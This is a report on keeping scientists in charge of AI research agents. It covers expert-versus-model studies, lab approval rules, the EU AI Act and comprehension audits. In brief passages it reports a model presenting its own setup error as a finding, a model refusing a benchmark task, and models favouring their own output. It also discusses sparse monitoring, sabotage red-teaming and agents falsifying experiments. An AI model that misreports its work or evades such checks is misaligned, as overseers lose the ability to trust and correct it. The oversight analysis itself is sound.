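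A laboratory could combine several of these remedies with little extra work. The A-Lab identified about 21 products a day. Suppose its software withheld its answer for two of them until a chemist had interpreted the pattern by hand. At half an hour each, this would take an hour a day. Over a 17-day campaign the chemist would interpret 34 patterns, and if the software was wrong one time in ten, there would be about a 97 percent chance that these included at least one of its errors. The chemist would get regular practice and would have to commit to an answer first, and the laboratory would learn how often the chemist and the software disagreed. This would be hard to keep up after months in which the software had been right every time, because the exercise would look like a waste of an hour. But the flight experiments suggest that people are worst at catching a machine's failures when it has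 been steadily reliable.

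## Whether the higher-level decisions stay with scientists

Keeping a chemist in practice at reading diffraction patterns makes sense only if the chemist's judgement still adds something. The argument that delegation lets scientists work at a higher level rests on the same assumption, which several studies from the second half of 2026 test. They all concern AI research and related work, where an experiment is often a training run and results come back within hours, so they are a better guide to research agents than to laboratories that heat materials or grow yeast.

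### Designing the experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared 20 language models with 24 human experts at designing experiments. Each of the eight tasks set a fixed research problem in an area such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The expert or model only described the experiments. A separate agent, the same one throughout, wrote the code, ran it on a single AI chip and reported the results, which kept coding skill out of the comparison. Every attempt had a budget of 40 chip hours. The main measure was

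multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours,

where both figures are the hours needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37). Where the expert needed all 40 hours, a model with that multiplier would need about 17. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

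"The expert" here means the best human attempt at each task, and each task had at least two experts. Opus 5.5 therefore outperformed a composite of the eight best attempts rather than any one of the 24 people. This is a demanding standard because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's average run with the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed the result.

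Each task came with a fast and reliable score, which suited the models. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a second version that hid the scoring method. On these versions, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the harder versions, which might have slowed them just as much. But most scientists work without such a score, so the multiplier of 2.3 is probably too high for ordinary research.

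People were still better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell a real improvement from luck.

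The experiment found no difference in originality between people and models. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. About 20 percent of them tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent changed a part. Experts may well be more inventive over a career than over 40 chip hours, but this experiment provides no evidence of that.

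### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gave every participant the problem, so it could not test who is better at finding one. *rTaste* (2026) came closer by asking models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but most either tested the paper itself or extended it in a way many researchers would have thought of, and few opened a new direction. The study had no human comparison group, so researchers given the same paper might have done no better.

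*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with people at choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-scored proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

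Each model's margin of error was about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The researchers' lead over the models is also less certain than it looks. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before their discussions, and the models had no such discussions. More fundamentally, TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

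Claude Opus 5 was about level with the experts at designing experiments in the four TasteVal tasks, but near chance at choosing between proposals in TASTE. These may be separate abilities, or researchers' preferences may be a poor guide to what works, in which case TASTE understates the models' ability to judge proposals. Finding out would require carrying out both proposals in many of the pairs, which would be slow and expensive.

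### Doing a whole piece of research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and compared their work with the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Epoch would be content to hand a task over to a model that met all of them.

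*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in its November round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model that scores 82 percent may have met the easier items and done less than 82 percent of the job. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only that conclusion would have been misled about what the models could do, though a researcher who looked at the empty answers would probably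 have suspected the setup.

The November models had similar weaknesses in research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model decide when it needs a person's help.

Epoch chose the tasks and set the standard, and another employer might accept rougher work. Models can also come to meet that standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

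### Who leads inside AI companies

Companies that build these models can hand decisions to them sooner than anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such companies publish the share of their research that AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

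IT之家 also reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, including the 26 percent that it led.

A third figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of sessions with its coding agent, in which a classifier attributed each decision to Claude or to the user. The table shows what each figure counts:

| Figure | What it counts | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26 percent | Anthropic's AI research and development, sorted by task | Gives a high-level prompt and supervises |
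| Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent | The same work, including the 26 percent | Works with Claude, or only supervises |
| People make 70 percent of planning decisions and 20 percent of execution decisions | Decisions in coding sessions with Claude | Mostly settles what to build, and leaves most of the how to Claude |

On these figures, people still did more than supervise in about three quarters of Anthropic's AI research and development. "Leads" refers to carrying out a task, not to choosing it. It is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, and Anthropic found no work at level 5, where no person is involved. An obvious weakness of the method is that Claude investigated how staff carried out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

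Outside evidence also suggests that people still direct the most important work. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, mainly because AI was helping researchers, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

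But the agent does some of the planning too. In the coding sessions, planning decisions included which approach to take and what counts as done, and Claude made about 30 percent of them. Deciding what counts as done is much like choosing the metric in the Toronto experiment, which was not a routine decision.

Human supervision can also be very limited. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Each week, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of finished work, and about 50 of them go to a human reviewer. This is a safety measure rather than a review of the science, and the staff who set a task presumably look at the results, but people can still read only a tiny share of what the agents do.

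### Keeping people in charge because they decide better

One reason to leave a decision with a scientist is that the scientist will make it better than the machine would. Another is that the decision concerns goals, risks or values that people should settle, whether or not they are the better judges. The studies so far are almost entirely about the first reason.

Competence is an attractive reason to leave a decision with scientists because experiments can test it for each kind of decision. On the current evidence, a laboratory should have people decide whether a surprising result is real and whether a piece of research is good enough to use. It should be less confident that it needs them to choose the next training run. DiscoveryAgent's steered run slightly outperformed its unsteered one, which is also consistent with keeping scientists involved for their competence, though one run is weak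 evidence.

Scientists could lose their lead over models in higher-level decisions, and nobody knows when. In TasteVal, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would close 90 percent of it by October 2030. Experts may already have lost their lead on the first measure, but they could keep it for years on something like the third, for which there is no human comparison.

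Scientists' skill can change too. If a laboratory keeps its scientists in charge because of their skill but gives them no practice, that skill will decline and the argument for keeping them in charge will stop holding sooner.

Even a scientist who has become the weaker judge can improve the results. Suppose that an agent picks the better of two experiments 80 percent of the time, a scientist does so 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 38 percent of the choices, and the agent will be right in 63 percent of those disagreements. A scientist who always overrules the agent will lower the success rate from 80 to 70 percent. But the scientist will disagree with 70 percent of the agent's mistaken choices, so if the laboratory runs both experiments whenever the scientist and the agent disagree, it will find the better one 94 percent of the time.

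That is a real contribution, but it doesn't put the scientist in charge, because the scientist flags a possible problem and the result of an experiment determines what happens next. This approach also requires extra experiments in more than a third of cases. The gain would be smaller in practice, since agents and scientists learn from much of the same literature and will share some mistakes.

### Keeping people in charge because the decision is theirs

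A patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right to recommend it. The surgeon knows more about the likely result, but the patient has to live with it. The case for authority over research decisions is similar. Someone has to decide whether to work on a rare disease or a common one, whether a slightly higher yield justifies a toxic solvent, and how much risk a laboratory may impose on its neighbours. A benchmark can't settle these choices, because somebody must first decide what counts as a good outcome. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the scores before any model started, so even a multiplier of 100 would not show that the scores were worth raising.

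This reason doesn't weaken as models improve. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if AI companies coordinate to slow down. The companies might then delegate less to their models because of the risks of moving fast, no matter how good the models had become at the work.

The two grounds can apply to the same decision and are easy to confuse. According to The State of AI, a commentary site, a report by Anthropic names choosing goals as the area where Claude still falls short. This is a claim about competence, and if competence were the only reason for people to choose the goals, they would have to give up the choice once Claude got better at it.

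A scientist's authority to decide is harder to justify than a patient's. The patient decides about their own body, whereas a chemist may be deciding about other people's money and the air they breathe. The argument from the patient's case is therefore a good reason for some person to decide, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to the scientist at the bench, since it supports control by funders, regulators and the public at least as much.

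Insisting on a human choice can also do harm. If an agent were better at finding the cancer projects that would save the most lives, and saving lives was the agreed goal, fewer lives would be saved if a scientist insisted on choosing the projects personally. Defenders of human authority can reply that people should set the goal and delegate the search. That works only if the goal and the search stay separate, and the coding sessions suggest that they often don't, since the agent makes some of the decisions about what counts as done.

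Authority also requires some competence. A person can't accept a risk on anyone's behalf without understanding roughly what might happen. They don't have to judge better than the machine, so the argument from authority still holds when scientists are no longer the better judges. But they do have to understand the options, and a scientist who reads only the agent's recommendation may not.

### When results keep overruling the scientist

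Some would say that the distinction makes no practical difference, because a scientist whose decisions usually turn out worse than the agent's is only nominally in charge. Imagine that a scientist has rejected an agent's plans 20 times, and later experiments showed that 18 of those rejections were mistakes. The scientist can still reject the next plan, but has little reason to. After another rejection, a manager will ask why the group lost another three weeks, and rival groups that accept their agents' plans will publish first.

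This view is correct for choices about means. If the only question is which experiment will reach an agreed target soonest, the scientist's approval has become a formality. The laboratory should say that it has delegated the decision and use the scientist's time elsewhere. Keeping the approval step would mislead outsiders about who decided and get the scientist blamed for choices they had no good reason to change.

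The view fails for goals and risks, because results cannot refute a preference the way they can refute a prediction. Suppose a chemist rejects a toxic solvent despite expecting it to give a higher yield. If another laboratory then reports the higher yield, that result does not show that the chemist was wrong. Results can still give the chemist good reason to reconsider, for example if the safer solvent produces nothing, but the chemist is then weighing new information and still makes the decision.

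Scientists face pressure to defer in these cases too. A laboratory that ranks its groups by yield will treat the chemist's refusal as an error, regardless of its written policy on human control. The chemist has authority only if the laboratory accepts "that risk isn't worth it" as a sufficient reason, along with any resulting loss of yield. Useful evidence would include how often people overruled an agent for reasons of risk or purpose, and whether those decisions stood after the agent's plan turned out to be more productive.

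## Approval rules for hazardous work, and what the law requires

A chemist can refuse the use of a toxic solvent only if asked before the robot opens the bottle. A laboratory can therefore decide in advance which of an agent's actions need a person's consent. The difficulty is keeping the list short enough that people still read each request before approving it.

### Sorting actions by risk

Under approval by risk, a laboratory sorts the agent's actions by how much harm they could do, whether they are reversible, and how much they cost. Harmless, reversible and cheap actions go ahead. The others either go ahead and are recorded in a log that someone must read, or wait for consent.

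Suppose an agent is trying to improve the yield of a reaction in a robotic chemistry laboratory.

| Action | Possible harm | Can anyone undo it? | Cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a measurement | None beyond the first measurement | Nothing to undo | A few minutes | Goes ahead alone |
| Run 20 extra reactions overnight, within the approved limits | Low | No, the materials are gone | A few hundred dollars | Goes ahead; a chemist reads the log next morning |
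| Heat a reaction above the approved range | Fire or a burst vessel | No | Small | Waits for a chemist |
| Order a controlled reagent | Serious if someone misuses or mishandles it | Only until delivery | Small | Waits for a chemist and the safety officer |

An action's worst property should decide its class. Averaging the three properties might put the reagent order in the same class as the overnight reactions, because the reagent is inexpensive and the laboratory would have about a day to cancel the order.

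The earlier rule that an agent should ask when p × q × L > c supports making the third action wait for approval. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the higher temperature is dangerous, the chemist would notice half of the dangerous cases, and the lab would lose 2,000 hours of work in an accident. Asking then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 10 hours on average and takes perhaps half an hour. The risk of injury, which this calculation leaves out, makes the case for asking stronger.

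However, a fixed list of actions is limited because the same action can have very different consequences in different contexts (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Risks of AI scientists*). Heating an open flask and heating a sealed one may be the same command to a robot. The paper also describes users who ask for harmless components that become dangerous in combination. A laboratory therefore has to classify some sequences of actions as well as single ones, which is much harder because there are many more sequences.

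### What researchers have proposed

Synthetic biologists work in a cycle called design-build-test-learn. They design a genetic sequence, build the organism that carries it, test how the organism behaves, and use the results in the next design. The trade magazine R&D World describes a framework from the journal SLAS Technology in which AI agents run the whole cycle. One agent designs genomes, another directs the robots that build and measure the organisms, a third interprets the data, and a fourth coordinates the others.

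The framework describes fully blind automation as ethically unacceptable and calls for a person to validate the work at every transition in the cycle. People would keep the final say over hypotheses and oversee resources, biosafety and regulatory compliance. They would also need to be able to audit and understand the AI's reasoning.

According to R&D World, one project may need hundreds of cycles. Validating all four transitions in each of 200 cycles would require 800 validations, or 200 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The transitions also differ in risk. A mistake between design and build may be irreversible because a sequence in a file becomes a living organism, while only files change between learning and the next design. If safety were the only concern, a laboratory could check the first transition every time and the last one occasionally. Validation is also meant to keep people accountable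 for the conclusions, which is a reason to check the other transitions too, though not necessarily in every cycle.

Tobias and Wahab, in their policy review for Royal Society Open Science, recommend that people who know the experiment approve every plan and all code the machines will run. The reviewers would consider the hazards of the materials, the biological sequences and strains, waste disposal, and how to contain a spill and shut down safely. Once they approve the plan and the code, the system should prevent changes to either.

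Tobias and Wahab also want a supervisor who can pause or end any experiment, and alarms for unauthorised access or unexpected hazardous products. If an AI system tried to conceal or falsify details of an experiment, the supervisor could stop it, and the laboratory should report the incident to the authorities. One of their reasons is that no legal system holds machines liable for damage, so people harmed by an experiment could struggle to obtain compensation if no person was responsible for it.

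Approving every plan is awkward in a closed loop, because the software writes the next plan only after it has the previous result. The A-Lab would have needed about 21 approvals a day, or a single approval for a range of recipes. A single approval is more practical, but safety then depends on how carefully someone chose the range. If plans are locked, researchers also need an official way to reopen them, which the Toronto interface lacked. The researcher's workaround was harmless, but people who have to bypass a lock to do ordinary work will get used to bypassing it.

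Tang and colleagues propose the broadest framework. It has three parts:

- Human regulation would require certificates for developers and licences for users, who would first complete training and pass a test. Institutional boards with expertise in AI safety would review autonomous research, much as ethics boards review clinical studies. Outside monitors would mostly see anonymised patterns of use, and would receive details only of critical incidents.
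- Agent alignment would train agents on records of how experts carry out research, with feedback on whole sequences of actions. Testers would try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Each agent would begin with restricted, low-risk tasks and gain autonomy as it met safety targets.
- Agent regulation and environmental feedback would control the agent's use of tools and make it respond to conditions in the laboratory. Agents would try risky procedures in simulation first. One option is for a committee of human experts to approve every request that involves a critical tool.

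The framework also separates decisions by urgency into those that need an immediate response, a quick response, or a full risk assessment. The most dangerous moments may leave no time for consent. If a reaction overheats, the system has to act before a committee could meet, so Tang and colleagues would have it choose from responses that people have already validated.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough checks slow the work down and that international enforcement would be difficult. Letting a system gain autonomy in steps is also a problem when accidents are rare, because after 100 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). That rate might be acceptable for dye spills, but not for pathogen releases. Tobias and Wahab note that working with small quantities limits most chemical accidents,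 but an escaped organism can reproduce.

### Screening at remote laboratories

Some scientists send instructions over the internet to a cloud laboratory, which runs their experiments for them. The laboratory's staff may not know the purpose of an experiment, and the customer, who does, can't see the room. Tobias and Wahab warn that this makes a knowledgeable person less likely to notice a mistake, such as a mislabelled material, in time to intervene.

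Cloud laboratories can screen customers by checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate reason to do the work. They can also screen orders by comparing the materials, biological sequences and likely products with known hazards, and sending unclear cases to a specialist. Both checks can happen before any lab work begins. The person doing them has no stake in the customer's results, though the company has a financial interest in accepting the order.

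Tobias and Wahab quote the developers of Coscientist, an AI system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. The developers found that it made harmful experiments easier for untrained people, but they considered a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than machines simply connected to the internet. Tobias and Wahab add that commercial laboratories have an interest in staying in business.

Screening orders one at a time would still miss a customer who divided a dangerous project into harmless parts. To catch this, a laboratory would have to look at all of a customer's orders together, and perhaps compare them with orders placed elsewhere. Customers who want to keep their research confidential would have reason to object.

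### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union has turned human oversight into a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

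- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

This list covers authority, information and competence, but not time, the fourth condition for a meaningful role. It also doesn't generally require consent before the system acts, so a human on the loop with a working stop button could be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

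The Article is also about preventing harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The A-Lab's misidentified powders threatened none of these, so a laboratory could comply fully and still publish the same mistakes.

The duty regarding automation bias may be difficult to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the problems of enforcing it and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a reviewer who understands automation bias may still be unable to examine each request carefully with 60 to approve in a morning.

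These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. That amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the new law, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The lawmakers blamed the postponement on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

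### How much laboratory work the Act covers

Most autonomous research systems will probably never come under Article 14, partly because the Act exempts research. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems or models, or their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". One reason for the exemption, according to the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is respect for the freedom of science.

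A program that a university builds to run its own experiments seems to fit the exemption. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 does not, even when it designs experiments for Ginkgo, because its developer made it for many other uses. Software that both chooses experiments and checks products for sale would also fail the "sole purpose" test.

A second exemption covers research on AI systems before they reach the market or enter service, but *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that it excludes testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing a system or model may end its exemption and make its authors liable under the Act. The wording is unclear, though, and a court might read the exemption more generously.

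But losing the exemption would not make a system high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Laboratory research is not among them. A system outside the high-risk category may have to meet transparency rules, but most systems have no obligations. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate of 85 percent for systems with no obligations, made when the Commission was preparing its proposal.

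Cuatrecasas reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight. Adding a person therefore doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

Product safety law offers another route, because a robotic laboratory might count as machinery, and AI that serves as a safety component of a machine can be high-risk. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amended definition of a safety component covers AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes AI intended only for automation or better performance. Software that shuts down the robots when it detects a gas leak could qualify, but software that chooses which chemicals to mix probably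 would not, even though its choice could cause the leak.

Outside the European Union, ordinary safety law still matters. Tobias and Wahab point to mandatory workplace-safety rules in the United States, which apply whether a person or a program chose the experiment. Public funders could also require human oversight through grant terms or facility rules, and could do so faster than a legislature. The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science, and British public funding for autonomous laboratories would be obvious places for such a condition. Public funding doesn't guarantee that the condition exists, so anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check the terms of the particular grant or facility.

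### When approval becomes a signature

The main criticism of approval requirements is that people can sign off without scrutinizing what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do, but rarely address whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision point. Approval fatigue makes the problem worse. Approving a request without reading it may be more harmful than having no approval at all, because colleagues will assume that somebody checked.

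One response is to require fewer approvals and choose more carefully which actions need them. Suppose the agent in the chemistry example takes 100 actions a day. If each needed a five-minute approval, a chemist would spend more than eight hours a day approving them. If 90 went ahead without review, eight were logged and two waited for approval, the chemist could spend half an hour on each of those two and finish in an hour. The drawback is that nobody checks the 90 beforehand, so a mistake in sorting the actions matters more than a mistake in any single approval.

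Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the approvals that remain. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch, so that the reviewer sees related actions together. This should also make it easier to notice steps that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, provided the reviewer sees the batch before the robots carry it out. The system can offer several alternatives instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The reviewer should also not be someone who benefits from approval. A doctoral student who needs one more result for a thesis is a poor choice as sole approver of a risky reaction, which is why the reagent order in the example also goes to the safety officer.

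Tobias and Wahab want visual symbols and short plain-language summaries to make review as easy as possible. This conflicts somewhat with the advice of Mitchell and colleagues, who worry about oversimplified plans that are easy to skim and about agents that describe their work inaccurately. A laboratory could reduce the conflict by having separate software produce the summary from the code that the robots will run, so that the reviewer would see the actual temperatures and chemicals regardless of what the agent had written.

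The other reply is to use automatic limits, which don't depend on anyone staying alert. A heater can have a cut-off, and a purchasing account can reject controlled reagents unless a second person unlocks it. Tang and colleagues recommend restricting agents to a fixed set of actions, and give the example of a coding agent that can read files but not write them. Such limits, like the Toronto software's block on early submissions, work equally well at any hour.

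Automatic limits protect only against dangers that someone foresaw. A maximum temperature that is safe for one solvent may be far too high for another, and the cut-off stays the same if the agent changes the solvent. The laboratory therefore has to treat a new solvent as a change to the limits, which a chemist must approve first. If such requests come only a few times a week, the chemist has time to look up the new solvent's boiling point.

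## Tests of understanding and rules of accountability

A chemist who looks up a solvent's boiling point before raising a temperature limit is using knowledge that the approval rule doesn't test. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing such knowledge with a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of research must explain it without AI help. Audit agents, by contrast, examine the research itself.

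### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues wrote their proposal for companies that develop advanced AI. Outside auditors would spend months inside the company, with access to its code, documents and plans. A single audit would go like this:

1. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training method. They may choose it for its importance, because of warning signs such as a drop in review comments, or at random. They study it without telling the people who did the work.
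2. The company then learns of the audit and proposes who will attend. The auditors compare the names with the history of the work. They can call in anyone who had a real part in it and disregard anyone who had none.
3. The meeting follows at short notice and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers. They must also say when an answer draws on something they learned after finishing the work.
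4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
5. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution. The company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap.
6. The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile. The board should rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, because a second meeting would give the team time to study.
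7. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses the right to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

Individuals face no discipline for a failure. Nor does any one person have to know everything, as long as at least one contributor can answer on each important aspect. The required depth depends on the subject:

- Contributors need a deep understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code, and the research process, including why they changed course.
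- They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- They need only a limited understanding of a model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, which the whole industry understands poorly.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which they drafted with an AI model. In one, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and passes the best-scoring one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that runs that stop early drop out of the ranking. A colleague then opens the code and finds that the software instead gives those runs the median score of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, nobody present knows whether one has, and the team fails.

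In the other case, an engineer gets an odd test result, repeats the test, gets a normal result and carries on. The engineer can't justify excluding the first result but understands the problem when the auditors raise it. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous.

As the second verdict shows, the audit can identify people who don't know what they built, but not those who know it and judge it badly. The A-Lab's staff might well have passed with their novelty claim intact, since they could presumably have explained why they counted disordered products as successes.

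The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of its contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

### What would change in a university or a robotic laboratory

A university would need a version that takes much less time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours each. Two researchers from another group could spend a day with a draft paper and its data, then question the group that wrote it for an hour, much as they would examine a thesis. But they may compete with that group for grants or want a favour from it later, so the university should rotate them and include somebody from outside.

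The contribution would usually be a paper or an experimental campaign, and the pause would delay a submission or the start of the next campaign. A robotic laboratory should not stop halfway through a run, because that could ruin the samples or leave a reaction in an unsafe state.

The required depth of understanding would also need to change. In a self-driving laboratory, somebody should deeply understand the objective, the search space, the constraints, the stopping rule, and how the software turns a raw measurement into a result. They could know less about the mathematics of the statistical model, as long as they knew how a higher κ changes the choice of experiments. The examiners could also give them a raw diffraction pattern and ask what else might explain it, which is harder to bluff about than a design.

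When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining team about two months to recover the missing understanding. Universities lose people more predictably than companies do. Doctoral students leave every year, so a good time to audit their work is shortly before they go. The professor should attend too, because otherwise a student could be examined alone on a project that the professor directs.

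### Whether people are reviewing less

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that human review is already declining. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and detected AI use from the traces that some coding tools leave.

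The 337 regular contributors in the study submitted a median of 6,260 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026, about 2.8 times as many. The table shows what happened to human review of accepted changes. The bottom row covers 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter.

| Type of change | Share with a human review, early 2024 | Same, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Same, June 2026 |
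|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77 percent | 79 percent | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | No such changes | 71 percent | No such changes | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 49 percent | 20 percent | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People still reviewed most changes but wrote less than half as many comments per line. Longer changes explain much of this drop. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change with no detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI also drew about 1.1 comments each.

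Fewer comments may mean that reviewers paid less attention, that the code had improved, or that an automated reviewer had already caught the obvious mistakes. The line counts include software-generated files that nobody is expected to read. AI use often leaves no trace, so the first row certainly includes some AI use. The fall to 20 percent for high-volume accounts mostly reflects a changing mix of projects. Among repositories active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44 percent of these accounts' changes in June 2026.

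Comments per line fell almost as much in the repositories that were active throughout, so the fall does not depend on that changing mix. This drop is a good reason to test whether people understand the code, though it can't show that they don't. Companies' private code may also differ from what they publish.

### Finding the point where oversight fails

The audit builds on an earlier idea about how much a supervisor needs to know. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least understanding that a person in a given role needs to oversee an AI system. It requires three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

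- Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in output that reads well.
- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without the AI's own summary.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise missing evidence or high risk, and to stop or refer the matter to someone else.

This threshold is lower than full manual skill. A programmer needn't remember a language's exact syntax, but must be able to work out how a program could fail. Lin and colleagues would test this without the AI, for example by having a programmer diagnose a planted bug or a doctor review a patient's chart that contains planted errors. A programmer who hands every bug straight back to the AI may have fallen below the threshold.

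Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because the AI compensates for a person's lost understanding until something unusual happens. The claim is plausible, but they support it with a diagram and earlier literature, and they give no method for locating the threshold. If ability declines gradually instead, a laboratory can still set a pass mark, but the mark would be a choice about acceptable risk, as it is in a driving test.

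Their most useful advice concerns people who can't reach the threshold. The institution should redesign the work, narrow the person's role, or move the responsibility to someone who can carry it, because leaving the person in place would mainly provide someone to blame.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines oversight at the level of the organisation. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Five of its 14 measures for AI companies bear most directly on human control, and the table compares these with the two tests of people.

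| Check | What it would detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | A team that can't explain a particular piece of work | A bad judgement that the team understands |
| Unaided test with planted errors | A person who can't find faults without AI | Ignorance of the current project |
| Red-teaming, in which staff tell an AI to sabotage a copy of the research process | Checks that fail to catch sabotage | Whether an AI would try it unprompted |
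| Software that tracks researchers' time | A fall in the hours people spend reviewing | How hard they think while reviewing |
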